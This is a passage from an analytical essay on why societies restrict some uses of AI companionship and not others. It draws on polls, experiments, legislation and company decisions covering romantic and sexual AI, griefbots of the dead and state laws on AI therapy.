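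Roth's definition fits children poorly because the law does not generally treat a 13-year-old's willingness as enough to permit a transaction. People who accept AI friends for adults may oppose them for children because children cannot judge the risks or are still learning how friendship works.

Concern about harm therefore better explains when these laws appeared, whom they protect and why adult use remains legal. A moral view of friendship helps explain some of what they forbid, particularly in New York's last two categories and in China's rule on replacing social interaction. The New York attorney general can add new "unsafe" features, and those choices could help distinguish the two explanations. Adding features that studies have linked to dependence or distress would fit a concern with harm, but safety would be a much less convincing reason for barring a form of companionship that trials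 have found to be good for teenagers.

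## Synthetic intimacy: romantic and sexual AI

Repugnance alone does not seem to be enough to produce bans on adult use of AI. Of the 100 uses in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, participants considered romance with an AI robot the most unnatural. Yet no American state seems to have stopped adults from dating a chatbot or buying a sex robot, and the bills that mention AI marriage forbid something that is already impossible.

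### What the polls measure

Most polls ask people whether they would want an AI romance themselves, and very few would. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American adults that April, 78 percent said they could "definitely not" have a romantic relationship with a chatbot, about 6 percent thought they could, and 1 percent said they already had. Among adults under 30, 10 percent thought they could, according to YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*. YouGov's *Do you think you could ever have an erotic or sexualized relationship* (2025) asked about sex instead, and 81 percent ruled it out completely.

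These answers show how small the market is, but they don't measure how many people want to ban it, since many people who would definitely not join a monastery, for example, don't want monasteries abolished.

In the April survey, 92 percent of respondents also wanted to forbid AI tools from producing sexually explicit content depicting children, and 88 percent wanted to forbid such content depicting real adults who had not consented. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans want AI safeguards by a 9 to 1 margin* found overwhelming support, among Trump and Harris voters alike, for stopping companies from offering sexual chatbots to minors. The public therefore wants bans that protect children and people who have not consented. But the published April results include no question about erotica that an adult requests and that depicts nobody real, and nobody seems to have asked a national sample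 whether the law should stop willing adults from using sexual AI.

Opinion also differs by age. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies. Almost half of young adults expected AI romance to make people happier over the next decade by giving emotional support, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over. Disapproval will fall if young adults keep this view as they age, but one survey can't show whether they will.

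### The robot brothel experiment

The best evidence on why people condemn sex with robots comes from *Moral psychology of sex robots* (Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked visitors to two Helsinki libraries to read a short story set in 2035, in which a 30-year-old on a business trip visits a brothel and pays in cash. The story varied whether the customer was married or single, and whether a sign said that all the workers were real humans or that nobody could tell the robots from humans. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they condemned the customer's actions, the purchase of sex and the customer's character.

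The table gives the results of the main study, which had 260 participants. Each figure is the midpoint between the women's average and the men's.

| What participants condemned | Married, human worker | Married, robot | Single, human worker | Single, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's actions | 3.93 | 3.11 | 2.67 | 2.46 |
| Paying for sex | 4.38 | 3.37 | 3.54 | 3.24 |
| The customer's character | 4.50 | 3.67 | 3.31 | 3.20 |

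Participants condemned the robot's customers less than a human sex worker's customers on every measure. The difference was between 0.8 and 1 point for married customers, but at most 0.3 for single customers. Participants therefore seem to have treated the robot mainly as a partial excuse for adultery. If they had objected chiefly to the exploitation of sex workers, replacing the worker with a machine should have reduced their condemnation of single customers just as much.

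Disgust predicted condemnation better than concern about harm did. Participants rated how disgusting they found situations such as overhearing two strangers having sex. Each extra point of sexual disgust was associated with about half a point more condemnation of the customer's actions. Concern about purity and decency was similarly associated with condemnation. Concern about harm predicted condemnation in a pilot study of 172 people but not in the main study.

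This seems to support the repugnance explanation, with two reservations. First, sexual disgust and concern for purity predicted condemnation of customers whether the worker was a human or a robot, so they may reflect a strict view of sex in general that people extended to machines. Second, the harm questionnaire measured how much participants cared about suffering, not whether they thought sex robots cause any. Someone who cares about harm but sees none in a robot brothel would have no reason to condemn the customer.

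The participants were also young, educated Finns who had chosen to take part. They mildly disapproved of robot sex, whereas Americans rated its acceptability at 1.99 out of 7, although the two studies asked different questions.

Some opponents do argue from harm. The review *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* (2020) describes the position of the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who sees a female sex robot as a stand-in for a prostitute or sex slave. She argues that such robots reaffirm the idea of women as slaves and so harm users, their partners and society. The review notes that other scholars find this argument vague, and that it relies more on metaphor than on established theory. Richardson's argument resembles the claim that prostitution makes people value love less, for which Krawiec found no evidence.

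### Cheating with a machine

The results for married customers suggest that many people see sex with a robot as at least partly infidelity. Polls give different figures, depending on the act:

- Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI* reports that 24 percent of Americans consider flirting with AI to be cheating.
- In a survey of single people led by a Kinsey Institute researcher, nearly a third called sexting with an AI infidelity, and 29 percent said the same of a romantic connection, according to VICE's *People Are Cheating on Their Partners With AI*.
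- Alice 96.5's *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating?* gives a figure of 40 percent from a 2025 survey by the dating company Match.

Seventy-two percent of the same singles said a partner's sexting with another human would be a dealbreaker, more than twice the share who considered sexting with an AI to be infidelity. VICE nonetheless concludes that bots are "just a step behind" people as a threat to relationships.

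Younger people were more likely than older people to count flirting with AI as cheating, although they also expected more good from AI romance. These views are compatible, because someone who believes a chatbot can give real affection has more reason to be jealous of a partner's chatbot than someone who thinks of it as a toy.

Women may also take sex with a robot more seriously than men do. In the experiment reported in *Friends, Lovers or Nothing* (2020), women who read about a sex robot felt more jealousy and dislike than women who read about a robot built for platonic love. The type of robot made little difference to men. The researchers suggest that men may think of sex with a robot as masturbation, while women may think of it as an affair.

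Jealousy is a poor predictor of a ban. The wronged partner has been harmed, so the complaint is not repugnance in Roth's sense. Couples also usually settle such matters without the police. Most Americans disapprove of adultery, yet New York repealed its law against it in 2024.

### Bills against AI marriage

Several states have considered bills declaring that an AI system is not a person, and some sponsors have mentioned romance. Representative Cody Maynard of Oklahoma, quoted in the Kiowa County Press article *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, spoke of "stories of people trying to marry AI companions" and argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

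The table covers these bills and the other main measures that affect adults.

| Measure | Status | What it stops adults from doing |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee SB 837 (personhood) | Became law in April 2026 | Nothing they could do before |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 (personhood) | Passed the House but did not become law in 2026 | Nothing |
| Ohio HB 469 (personhood and marriage) | House hearings from October 2025; apparently not enacted | Nothing so far |
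| Tennessee SB 1493 (felony for training companions) | Became law in May 2026, as a study | Nothing |
| Age checks on pornography sites | In force in Texas and many other states | Viewing the sites without proving their age |
| Bans on childlike sex dolls | In force in Germany, Australia and several American states | Buying or, in some places, owning one |

Tennessee's personhood bill passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026). LegiList's *SB 837* explains that the bill generally excludes software and machines from the definitions of "person", "life" and "natural person" in the state's statutes. People may still have romantic relationships with chatbots and call them spouses, though the state would not have recognised such marriages even before the law.

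Romance was only one of the sponsors' reasons. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that have appointed robots as chief executives.

Oklahoma's bill passed the House in March 2026. LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no progress after 21 April, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the state adopted almost no AI rules that year. Maynard hopes to bring some of his ideas back.

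Ohio's proposal goes furthest on marriage and would bar AI systems from being a spouse or domestic partner of a human or another AI, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469*. Its sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, gave one reason that sounds like repugnance, telling News From The States that humans are made in the image of God and synthetic intelligence is not. But he also wanted courts to blame the human responsible for a wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". In the Ohio House of Representatives' *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn*, he says the bill is more about financial and legal decisions than marriage.

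These bills are still evidence of what legislators think voters want. They let a politician condemn AI marriage without taking anything away from voters who use AI companions or giving technology companies much reason to fight. The public probably agrees with them. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, participants on average rated it acceptable to delete an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" (4.75 out of 7). A forecaster who counted such bills as restrictions on AI romance would badly overestimate the backlash.

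### The felony that became a study

As introduced, Tennessee's SB 1493 would have made training AI to form emotional relationships with users a Class A felony, which carries 15 to 60 years in prison. Courts could also have ordered a company to retrain its system or shut it down until it complied, PPC Land reported.

The bill became law, but with completely different contents. On 23 April 2026, both chambers passed a version that requires the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR) to study AI and report by 31 January 2027. FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* records votes of 27–0 in the Senate and 88–0 in the House, followed by a 26–4 Senate vote to accept the House's changes. The governor signed it on 22 May.

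According to TACIR (2026), the legislature also postponed a bill that would have kept minors away from chatbots that could encourage self-harm. Legislators who postponed even a child safety rule were unlikely to imprison people for building companions for adults. The votes do not show why they retreated. Sponsors often introduce a drastic bill to start a discussion, and lobbying or constitutional concerns could also explain the change.

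### Where adults do face restrictions

The clearest bans on adult use concern sex dolls that look like children. Germany made it a crime in 2021 to make, sell or own one. Australia banned them in 2019, and several American states, including Florida and Tennessee, have also banned them. The US House of Representatives passed a federal ban in 2018, but the Senate did not pass it.

Making a childlike sex doll need not involve a real child. Supporters of bans argue that the dolls encourage abuse, while some opponents suggest that they might prevent it. There is little good evidence for either claim, and legislatures passed the bans without waiting for it. Many supporters would probably keep the bans even if research showed that the dolls reduced abuse, which would be consequence insensitivity. But the case is extreme because it combines sexual disgust with the protection of children, so it is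 weak evidence of how people would react to robots that resemble adults.

In 2018, Houston's city council changed its rules on adult businesses to forbid customers from using sex dolls on the premises. A Canadian company had planned to open a showroom where customers could try out a doll before buying it, and a Christian group that campaigns against sex trafficking had organised a petition against it. Customers could still take a doll home, so the council was evidently more concerned about a visible business resembling a brothel than about what people did in private.

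Age checks restrict adults less than a ban would. Texas requires them on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The law could cover a site devoted to erotic characters, but probably not a general chatbot. Adults who object to showing identification may stay away, but the law leaves the product available.

China goes further by applying its general obscenity law. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two people behind Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit, and they appealed. The charge concerned sexually explicit conversations, and Chinese law also punishes people who sell pornography written by humans. The case therefore reflects a long-standing objection to pornography more than a new objection to affection from machines.

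### Replika and OpenAI

Companies have done more than legislatures to limit erotic AI for adults. Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play in February 2023, days after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The authority cited risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Many users reacted as if someone they loved had changed overnight, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted contact details for suicide prevention services. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February.

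The loudest backlash came from customers who wanted the product back, which is unusual for a repugnant transaction. Their distress supports opposite conclusions, since it shows both that a sudden ban would hurt people and that users can become dependent on a feature that a company can remove at any time.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults. He defended the decision after heavy criticism, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (2025). OpenAI delayed the launch twice and shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia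 liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Repugnance is only one possible reason OpenAI retreated from its plans for an NSFW chatbot. The company said it first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). That is a concern about harm, which reassuring results would address. By then the parents of Adam Raine were also suing OpenAI over their son's death, so any failure of its age checks would have been very damaging. The company was also cutting back elsewhere. In the same week, it closed its video app, Sora, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney.

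Whatever the motive, the decision affected far more adults than Tennessee's felony bill did. Those adults still had alternatives, since Elon Musk's xAI had launched a flirtatious animated companion the previous summer.

Smaller companies depend on app stores and payment companies that can cut them off. Apple's rules forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic" apps, and Google's are similar, so developers of erotic chatbots often sell through their own websites. Card networks impose extra conditions on sellers of adult material, and some payment processors refuse to serve them.

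A small campaign can exploit this dependence on payment companies. In July 2025 the game stores Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games after an Australian group, Collective Shout, urged payment companies to act. The group objected mainly to games depicting rape and incest, but Itch.io temporarily hid nearly all its adult titles from search results. Such a campaign needs to convince only a few executives that a small amount of revenue is not worth the trouble, so it can succeed without the support of most voters or a legal argument that would hold up in court.

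### Why there are so few bans

American law is one obstacle to banning erotic chatbots. After *Lawrence v. Texas*, a state cannot punish private sexual conduct between adults merely because most people think it immoral. The First Amendment also protects most sexual writing for adults, though judges have not settled whether it protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, the judge in the Setzer case declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that early stage.

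Physical devices get less protection. Alabama bans the sale of sex toys, and a federal appeals court upheld its law in 2007. Another struck down a similar Texas law the following year. Alabama, Florida and Georgia, the states the first court covers, would therefore have a fair chance of defending a ban on sex robots.

The constitution cannot be the whole explanation for the lack of American bans on adult AI romance. Legislators also pass laws that courts may well strike down, so if many wanted a ban, there should be a long list of failed bills and lost court cases. Instead there seems to be only one felony proposal, which disappeared without a fight. Britain and Germany have no First Amendment, and they have not banned erotic chatbots for adults either.

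Other parts of repugnance theory help to explain the restraint. Neighbours can't see a conversation on a phone, and anyone who finds it revolting can avoid it, just as a parish can avoid an AI priest. There is also no poor seller for the public to protect. The users are few, and other people may ridicule them instead of asking for a law. Houston's showroom would have put the activity on a public street, where neighbours could see it.

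The legal and social explanations predict different things as sex robots become cheaper. If constitutional limits have kept legislators from acting, we should expect bans on robots before bans on chatbots, because courts protect devices less than words. If privacy matters more, cities will act against robot brothels but not against robots used at home.

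## Griefbots: AI simulations of the dead

Unlike sexual chatbots, which usually play invented characters, a griefbot imitates a real person who may never have agreed to it, so people can object on behalf of the dead as well as the user. Polls in Britain, Canada and the United States suggest that most people want no involvement with griefbots, but very few laws limit what an adult mourner can do with one in private.

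### How companies build and sell griefbots

Griefbots draw on whatever the dead person left behind, such as texts, emails, voicemails and photographs. Some products play back what the person recorded, while others generate new sentences in the person's style. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes an early example of each. After John Vlahos received a terminal diagnosis, his son James recorded about twelve hours of interviews with him and wrote a program that matched questions to his father's own stories, jokes and songs. Joshua Barbeau used a service called Project December, giving its language model some old messages from his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, and a short description of her. The model then generated sentences she had never said. John Vlahos helped make his own imitation, but no public record shows that Pereira agreed to hers.

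A bot that generates new sentences can also invent memories. *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'* (Beauchemin, 2026) tells the story of Rebecca Nolan, who lost her father at 14 and, fifteen years later, trained a bot on recordings of him. The bot described a camping trip that never happened, and Nolan argued with it. She used to imagine conversations with her father. Since making the bot, she feels that he has left her head and lives in a computer, and she wishes she had never made it.

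Some of these products are expensive. Eternos, which makes voice-based imitations of people who record themselves while alive, charges roughly $5,000, according to Worth's *Generative Ghosts Have Landlords*. Mladin (2024), in *AI and the Afterlife*, cites a price of about $7,300 per dead person at Chinese funeral businesses. Replika grew out of a bot that its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, built after a friend died.

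Shi and DiFranzo examined the public web pages of 93 products, including memorials for people and pets and general tools for copying a voice or personality. For 65 of them, the company either took the customer's word that the imitation was authorised or did not explain how it checked. Only 11 products described a clear way to report an impersonation or get one removed, so a woman who objects to her brother's bot of their mother would usually find no more than a general complaint form. Companies may have safeguards that their websites don't mention.

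### Why theory predicts opposition

A monthly fee for talking to one's dead father puts a market price on what Fiske and Tetlock would class as communal sharing. Advertising could cause even more offence. Worth describes a 2024 warning from Cambridge researchers that companies could slip advertisements to grieving users in a lost parent's voice. Their paper, *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, also points out that the dead person whose data goes into the bot, the person who holds the data afterwards and the person who talks to the bot may be three different people with conflicting wishes.

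If the dead person had agreed, that would remove the objection about consent but not the others. For *Remember You* (2026), researchers asked people in China who use griefbots about the view that the dead should "rest in peace" and stay out of everyday life. Someone who believes that would still object even if the dead person had consented and a trial had shown the bot to be safe.

Life insurers presented their product as a gift to the family. A company that helps customers record stories for their grandchildren can do the same, but this would be harder for a company that builds a bot from a dead woman's text messages.

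### The effect of consent

In August 2023, researchers asked 222 American adults about Catherine, a fictional woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends are considering using a company that would recreate her appearance and way of thinking from the texts, audio and images she left. Participants rated how socially acceptable this would be, from 1 to 5, first without knowing her wishes and then assuming that her parents had agreed. Finally, about half learned that Catherine herself had agreed before she died, and the rest that she had refused.

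| What participants knew | Share who called it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Nothing about Catherine's wishes | 11% |
| Her parents had agreed | 27% |
| Catherine had agreed | 58% |
| Catherine had refused | 3% |

Catherine's decision changed ratings by about 2.1 points on the five-point scale. All participants learned her answer, so there was no control group, but the averages allow a rough estimate of each answer's effect. Ratings started at 1.8 and rose by an average of 0.6 across the whole sample, 51 percent of whom learned that she had agreed. This implies that her agreement raised ratings by about 1.6 points and her refusal lowered them by about 0.5. Refusal had the smaller effect partly because ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, though most people also seem to treat silence almost like a refusal.

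Catherine's decision mattered most to participants who had initially called the idea unacceptable. Their ratings differed by 2.6 points depending on whether she agreed or refused, compared with 0.6 points among those who had found it acceptable. Few of these opponents can therefore have held a protected value against simulating the dead, since people with such a value would have objected whatever she wanted.

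Even with her agreement, 42 percent did not call the simulation acceptable, though some of them were neutral. Eriksson and colleagues' survey was more discouraging, since participants on average found even a self-made griefbot unacceptable. Question order may explain part of the difference, because participants who had just judged a case without consent could see exactly what had changed and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The sample was also small and excluded the third of respondents who failed a comprehension question.

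### Payment, likeness and age

National polls mostly ask what people would want for themselves. Pennington and Mladin (2023), in *Love, Grief, and Hope*, report a YouGov survey of 2,569 British adults for Theos, a religious think tank. Of the respondents, 14 percent said interacting with a digital version of a dead loved one would comfort them, and 62 percent said it would not. Only 11 percent wanted a digital version of themselves to live on after their death. In the American experiment, 28 percent would, in Catherine's place, have agreed to a simulation of themselves, but only 17 percent would have agreed to one of their daughter.

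CTV News reported that in Canada, 75 percent of respondents to a survey by Willful, a company that sells wills online, did not want a chatbot to capture their partner's memories and personality. Only 6 percent of respondents in Ontario wanted to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one, according to Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one*.

The respondent's age makes some difference, but much less than consent does. In the British poll, 21 percent of people aged 18 to 24 expected comfort from a digital loved one, compared with 10 percent of those aged 55 and over. In Canada, however, people in their late forties and fifties were slightly keener than other age groups. No published experiment seems to have varied the age of the griefbot's user, although legislators care a great deal about that.

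There is also little evidence on whether people object to charging for griefbots. *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* (Arbel and Lopez, 2025) reports that Americans broadly support memorials that the family controls, but overwhelmingly reject commercial or political uses of the dead, even by relatives. This fits the theory of taboo trade-offs, but it does not show whether people would object to a son paying a subscription to hear his mother's voice, which is very different from licensing her voice to a soap company.

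Imitation itself bothers people. Many respondents to one survey were comfortable with AI that helped with paperwork or memorial writing after a death, but most rejected or felt uneasy about avatars and clones of the dead, according to a press release on the website of KBEW 98 Country, an American radio station. Some of this unease may apply to copying anyone without permission. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports that 84 percent of Americans wanted protection against unauthorised AI copies of a person's voice or appearance, and the question was not limited to the dead.

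Of these features, consent has by far the strongest evidence, partly because it is the only one researchers have tested in an experiment.

### Public controversies, 2024 to 2025

Private griefbots rarely make the news. The main controversies have involved videos, advertisements and chatbots that strangers could see.

In March 2024, a video circulated in China in which an AI version of the dead celebrity Qiao Renliang greeted his fans. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video removed. Later reports said it had been taken down, although Shi and DiFranzo could not verify that every platform had removed it.

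That October, an American named Drew Crecente discovered a Character.AI chatbot with the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whose former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. A user had apparently created it without asking anyone. The company deleted it after the family complained.

A year later, OpenAI's new video app, Sora, let users put dead celebrities into invented scenes. The app required permission to depict living people but not historical figures. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate complained about users' disrespectful videos of him, and in mid-October 2025 OpenAI stopped the app from depicting him. It also let representatives of recently deceased public figures opt out. OpenAI continued to allow depictions of historical figures in general, citing free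 speech.

The reaction to the app 2wai in November 2025 was different because no dead person's family had complained. Calum Worthy, a co-founder of the company and former Disney Channel actor, posted an advertisement in which a pregnant woman talks to an avatar of her dead mother. The avatar later reads to the baby and still talks with him when he is an adult. Many viewers called the idea demonic or compared it to "Be Right Back", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a woman buys an imitation of her dead boyfriend. Others joked about having to pay to keep talking to the grandmother. The company does not seem to have withdrawn the app.

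The advertisement ended by showing the mother recording herself for the app while she was alive. Lack of consent therefore can't explain the disgust, which makes the episode better evidence of repugnance than the other three. But it shows only how people who chose to comment reacted to an advertisement, and they may not have been typical.

In the other cases, relatives objected to a specific imitation and asked for its removal. The companies could satisfy them without giving up the product.

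### American law after death

American law mainly protects the commercial value of dead people's identities. Many states let an estate control commercial uses of a dead person's name, image or likeness for 10 to 100 years, depending on the state, according to MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026). Several states considered introducing or lengthening such rights in 2026. A 2024 California law lets estates sue over unauthorised digital replicas in films and recordings, but only if the dead person's identity had commercial value.

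None of these laws does much about a widower who feeds his wife's emails to a chatbot at home. Peacock explains in *When the Dead Text Back* that the American right to privacy ends at death and that copyright does not cover much of the personal data that goes into a griefbot. Most states have a law on who may manage a dead person's online accounts. It gives priority to any choice the person made through the platform's settings, then to the will, and finally to the company's terms of service. Since most Americans die without a will, the company often decides.

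Legal scholars have proposed several remedies. In *Governing Ghostbots*, Edwards, Harbinja and McVey (2023) want courts to enforce a "do not bot me" clause in a will. They acknowledge that likeness laws may exist mainly to protect economic interests, but think the laws also reflect some concern for dignity and privacy. Peacock favours letting an estate have the dead person's data deleted within twelve months. In *A Right to Be Left Dead*, Mark Bartholomew supports a narrow right against unauthorised reanimation that would give way to important interests of the living.

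The main disagreement is over which protective rule should apply when the dead person left no instructions. Arbel and Lopez would presume that relatives may create a memorial unless somebody shows a reason to stop them, and would forbid commercial uses without explicit consent. The study of the fictional Catherine tentatively favors forbidding all simulations unless the person had agreed. Its participants' low rating of the case without known consent supports that rule, but Catherine's friends, not her family, wanted to recreate her, and the public may well trust a widow more than a group of friends.

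Some of the new chatbot laws may affect griefbots more than the likeness laws do. In California, a griefbot could count as a companion chatbot and need crisis procedures. Read literally, New York's rule against chatbots implying a personal relationship with a minor would stop a company from offering a 12-year-old a simulation of his dead mother, even if she had recorded it for him and his father approved. On that reading, the grandson in 2wai's advertisement could not legally have had those conversations in New York until he was an adult.

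### China's drafts and simulated relatives

For a few months, China considered a ban that would have applied to adults. The December 2025 draft of its rules on AI companions would have forbidden companies to simulate an elderly user's relatives or other people with "specific relationships" to the user. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes a translation of the article. Under it, an 80-year-old woman could not have bought a simulation of her dead husband, even if he had wanted her to have one.

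The final rules dropped this ban. The one they do contain, on virtual relatives for minors, has no exception for bereaved children.

The draft's ban is ambiguous evidence of repugnance. It would also have covered simulations of living relatives, which swindlers could use to defraud old people. The regulator encouraged AI companionship for the elderly, so its worry was evidently about AI that posed as their family. Either the risk of fraud or a belief that family relationships are special could explain that worry. The change in the final text suggests that the regulator considered the ban negotiable.

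A separate draft, published on 3 April 2026, covers "digital virtual humans", which include avatars based on real people. Companies would need explicit consent to use somebody's likeness or voice, according to Li's *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (2026). Fines would range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $28,000), depending on the violation, according to CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026).

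Neither account mentions the dead, who cannot give explicit consent. A strict reading would therefore forbid every griefbot whose subject had not agreed in advance, while a looser one would let the family consent instead. China's Civil Code already gives the family some say, because it lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over misuse of the person's name, likeness or reputation. That law would help Qiao's parents if a stranger misused their son's likeness, but it would not stop them from making a video of him themselves.

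The text was still a draft when the public consultation closed on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* (2026). The final wording may differ, as it did for companions. Roya News' *China moves to tighten controls as “digital deceased avatars” industry surges* (2026) describes renewed debate in April over footage of a woman talking to a digital version of her dead son. It also reports that Zhang Xinyu, 47, bought a digital version of her father after he died of cancer. Zhang said it had lifted her spirits, although some friends warned that the comfort was an illusion.

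### Why there is so little law

Organised interests help to explain why the law protects Elvis Presley's voice better than a retired teacher's. Record companies supported Tennessee's March 2024 law protecting singers' voices from AI imitation, and the actors' union supported California's law on dead performers. Both groups had money at stake, and ordinary dead people have no comparable lobby. Slow legislatures are not a convincing explanation, because Tennessee acted when good voice clones had been widely available for only about a year, and California enacted its first law on AI companions a year after the first famous lawsuit.

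The small number of users probably matters more, because few legislators will spend time on a product that hardly any of their voters have seen. Only 1 percent of the British respondents said they would turn to an AI grief counsellor for emotional support after a death. But something else must be holding legislators back too, because a small market also makes a ban easy to pass, with few customers to complain, and childlike sex dolls have few buyers as well.

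One possibility is that griefbots have produced few identifiable victims. The dead can't testify, and the relative best placed to complain for them is often the one who made the bot. When someone else makes it, as happened with Jennifer Crecente, the family can complain and the company can quickly delete it. Harm to users is also uncertain. Mladin cites the Oxford researcher Kirsten Smith, who says that trying to stay close to the dead is linked with poorer mental health. However, Smithsonian Magazine's *Would you chat with an AI ghost of a deceased loved one?* describes a study in which some users found comfort and closure. The study involved only 16 bereaved volunteers, who were already open to the idea and spent about 20 minutes with each of two bots while a researcher checked the replies. Neither finding gives legislators much evidence about the effects of a year of daily use.

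Sympathy for mourners probably also protects griefbots from backlash. Most people who would not want to talk to a simulation of their own husband would still hesitate to take one away from a widow. This is consistent with the support for family memorials that Arbel and Lopez found, and with people reserving their anger for advertisers, strangers and app companies.

Repugnance research correctly predicted that griefbots would disturb people, but this has not led to demands for a ban. A dispute over missing consent or a hidden advertisement seems more likely to produce a law than a general dislike of talking to the dead, and the law would probably require permission. A ban that applied even to griefbots of people who had recorded themselves for the purpose would be much stronger evidence of repugnance.

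## AI caregivers and AI therapists

In Friis and Riley's survey, childcare workers (5.86 out of 7) and marriage and family therapists (5.64) were among the occupations that Americans found most repugnant to automate. This repugnance has not turned directly into law. Six American states have banned AI therapy, but none seems to have passed a law about AI nannies. Public authorities in New York, Japan and South Korea have paid for robots for older people, although Eriksson and colleagues' participants found a robot that looks after an elderly parent less acceptable than an AI psychologist.

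### Attitudes to robots that care

In early 2012 a Eurobarometer poll for the European Commission asked almost 27,000 people where robots should be banned, and 60 percent chose the care of children, the old and disabled people. In the same poll, 86 percent said they would be uncomfortable if a robot minded their children or elderly parents. The question about bans combined three groups, so the results don't show which of them respondents were worried about. No ban followed, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits several uses of AI but not care robots.

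Americans were less hostile in 2017, when the Pew Research Center asked them about a robot that would keep an older person company and help them at home around the clock. Forty-one percent would want one for themselves or a relative, and 59 percent would not. Seventy percent thought such robots would ease the burden on families, but 64 percent thought they would leave older people feeling more isolated. Many respondents evidently expected the robot to help the relatives at the expense of the person it looked after. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that more than three quarters of respondents feared robotic care assistants would deprive patients of human contact.

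Those questions describe a machine that does much of a carer's work. In 2013 Japan's Cabinet Office asked about machines that help a human carer with tasks such as lifting. About 60 percent of respondents said they would want to use them when caring for somebody, and about 65 percent would want their own carers to use them. The wording can't explain the whole gap between the surveys, because Japan differs from Europe in many other ways. Support may have been slightly higher among people imagining their own care because some would rather have a machine than a daughter help them in the bathroom.

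Nearly all these respondents were imagining a need they did not yet have. *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of a therapy bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a study that included people who already had such a need. Nearly half of its respondents with mental health difficulties had used a chatbot for psychological support, and most of those users found it helpful. People who dislike a chatbot soon stop using it, so satisfied users are easy to find, but their answers suggest that a ban would take away something some patients value.

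### What the therapy laws forbid

A therapy law can forbid AI systems from posing as therapists, which is a protective rule. It can also, or instead, forbid them from giving therapy, which is a ban on adult use, at least for products sold as therapy.

| State | Enacted | Bars AI from giving therapy? | Bars AI from posing as a therapist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | June 2025 | Yes, if specifically programmed to do so | Yes |
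| Illinois | August 2025 | Yes | Yes, by barring the advertising of therapy |
| California | October 2025 | No | Yes |
| Tennessee | April 2026 | No | Yes |
| Maine | April 2026 | Yes | Yes, by barring the advertising of therapy |
| Nebraska | April 2026 | No | Yes |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, by barring the advertising of therapy |
| Rhode Island | June 2026, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, by barring the advertising of therapy |

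Colorado also prohibits AI therapy chatbots (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026), bringing the number of states that ban AI therapy to six. Ruder (2026) counts seven in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* by including Tennessee, where the law only forbids anyone to "advertise or represent" an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. The Tennessee law is less than a page long but lets people sue (LexBlog, 2026). Nebraska has a similar rule (Hooper Lundy, *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*).

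The most influential of these laws is Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent to use it to record or transcribe a session. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent decisions, detect emotions, or produce treatment plans without a licensed professional's review. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

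The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A woman in Chicago may therefore tell ChatGPT about her panic attacks every night and follow its advice, but a company may not sell her the same conversation as therapy, even if psychologists designed the chatbot and tested it for years. It is not always clear what counts as therapy, because the act's definition includes services that "improve" a person's mental health. A company that advertised an AI companion as a treatment for loneliness could violate the act.

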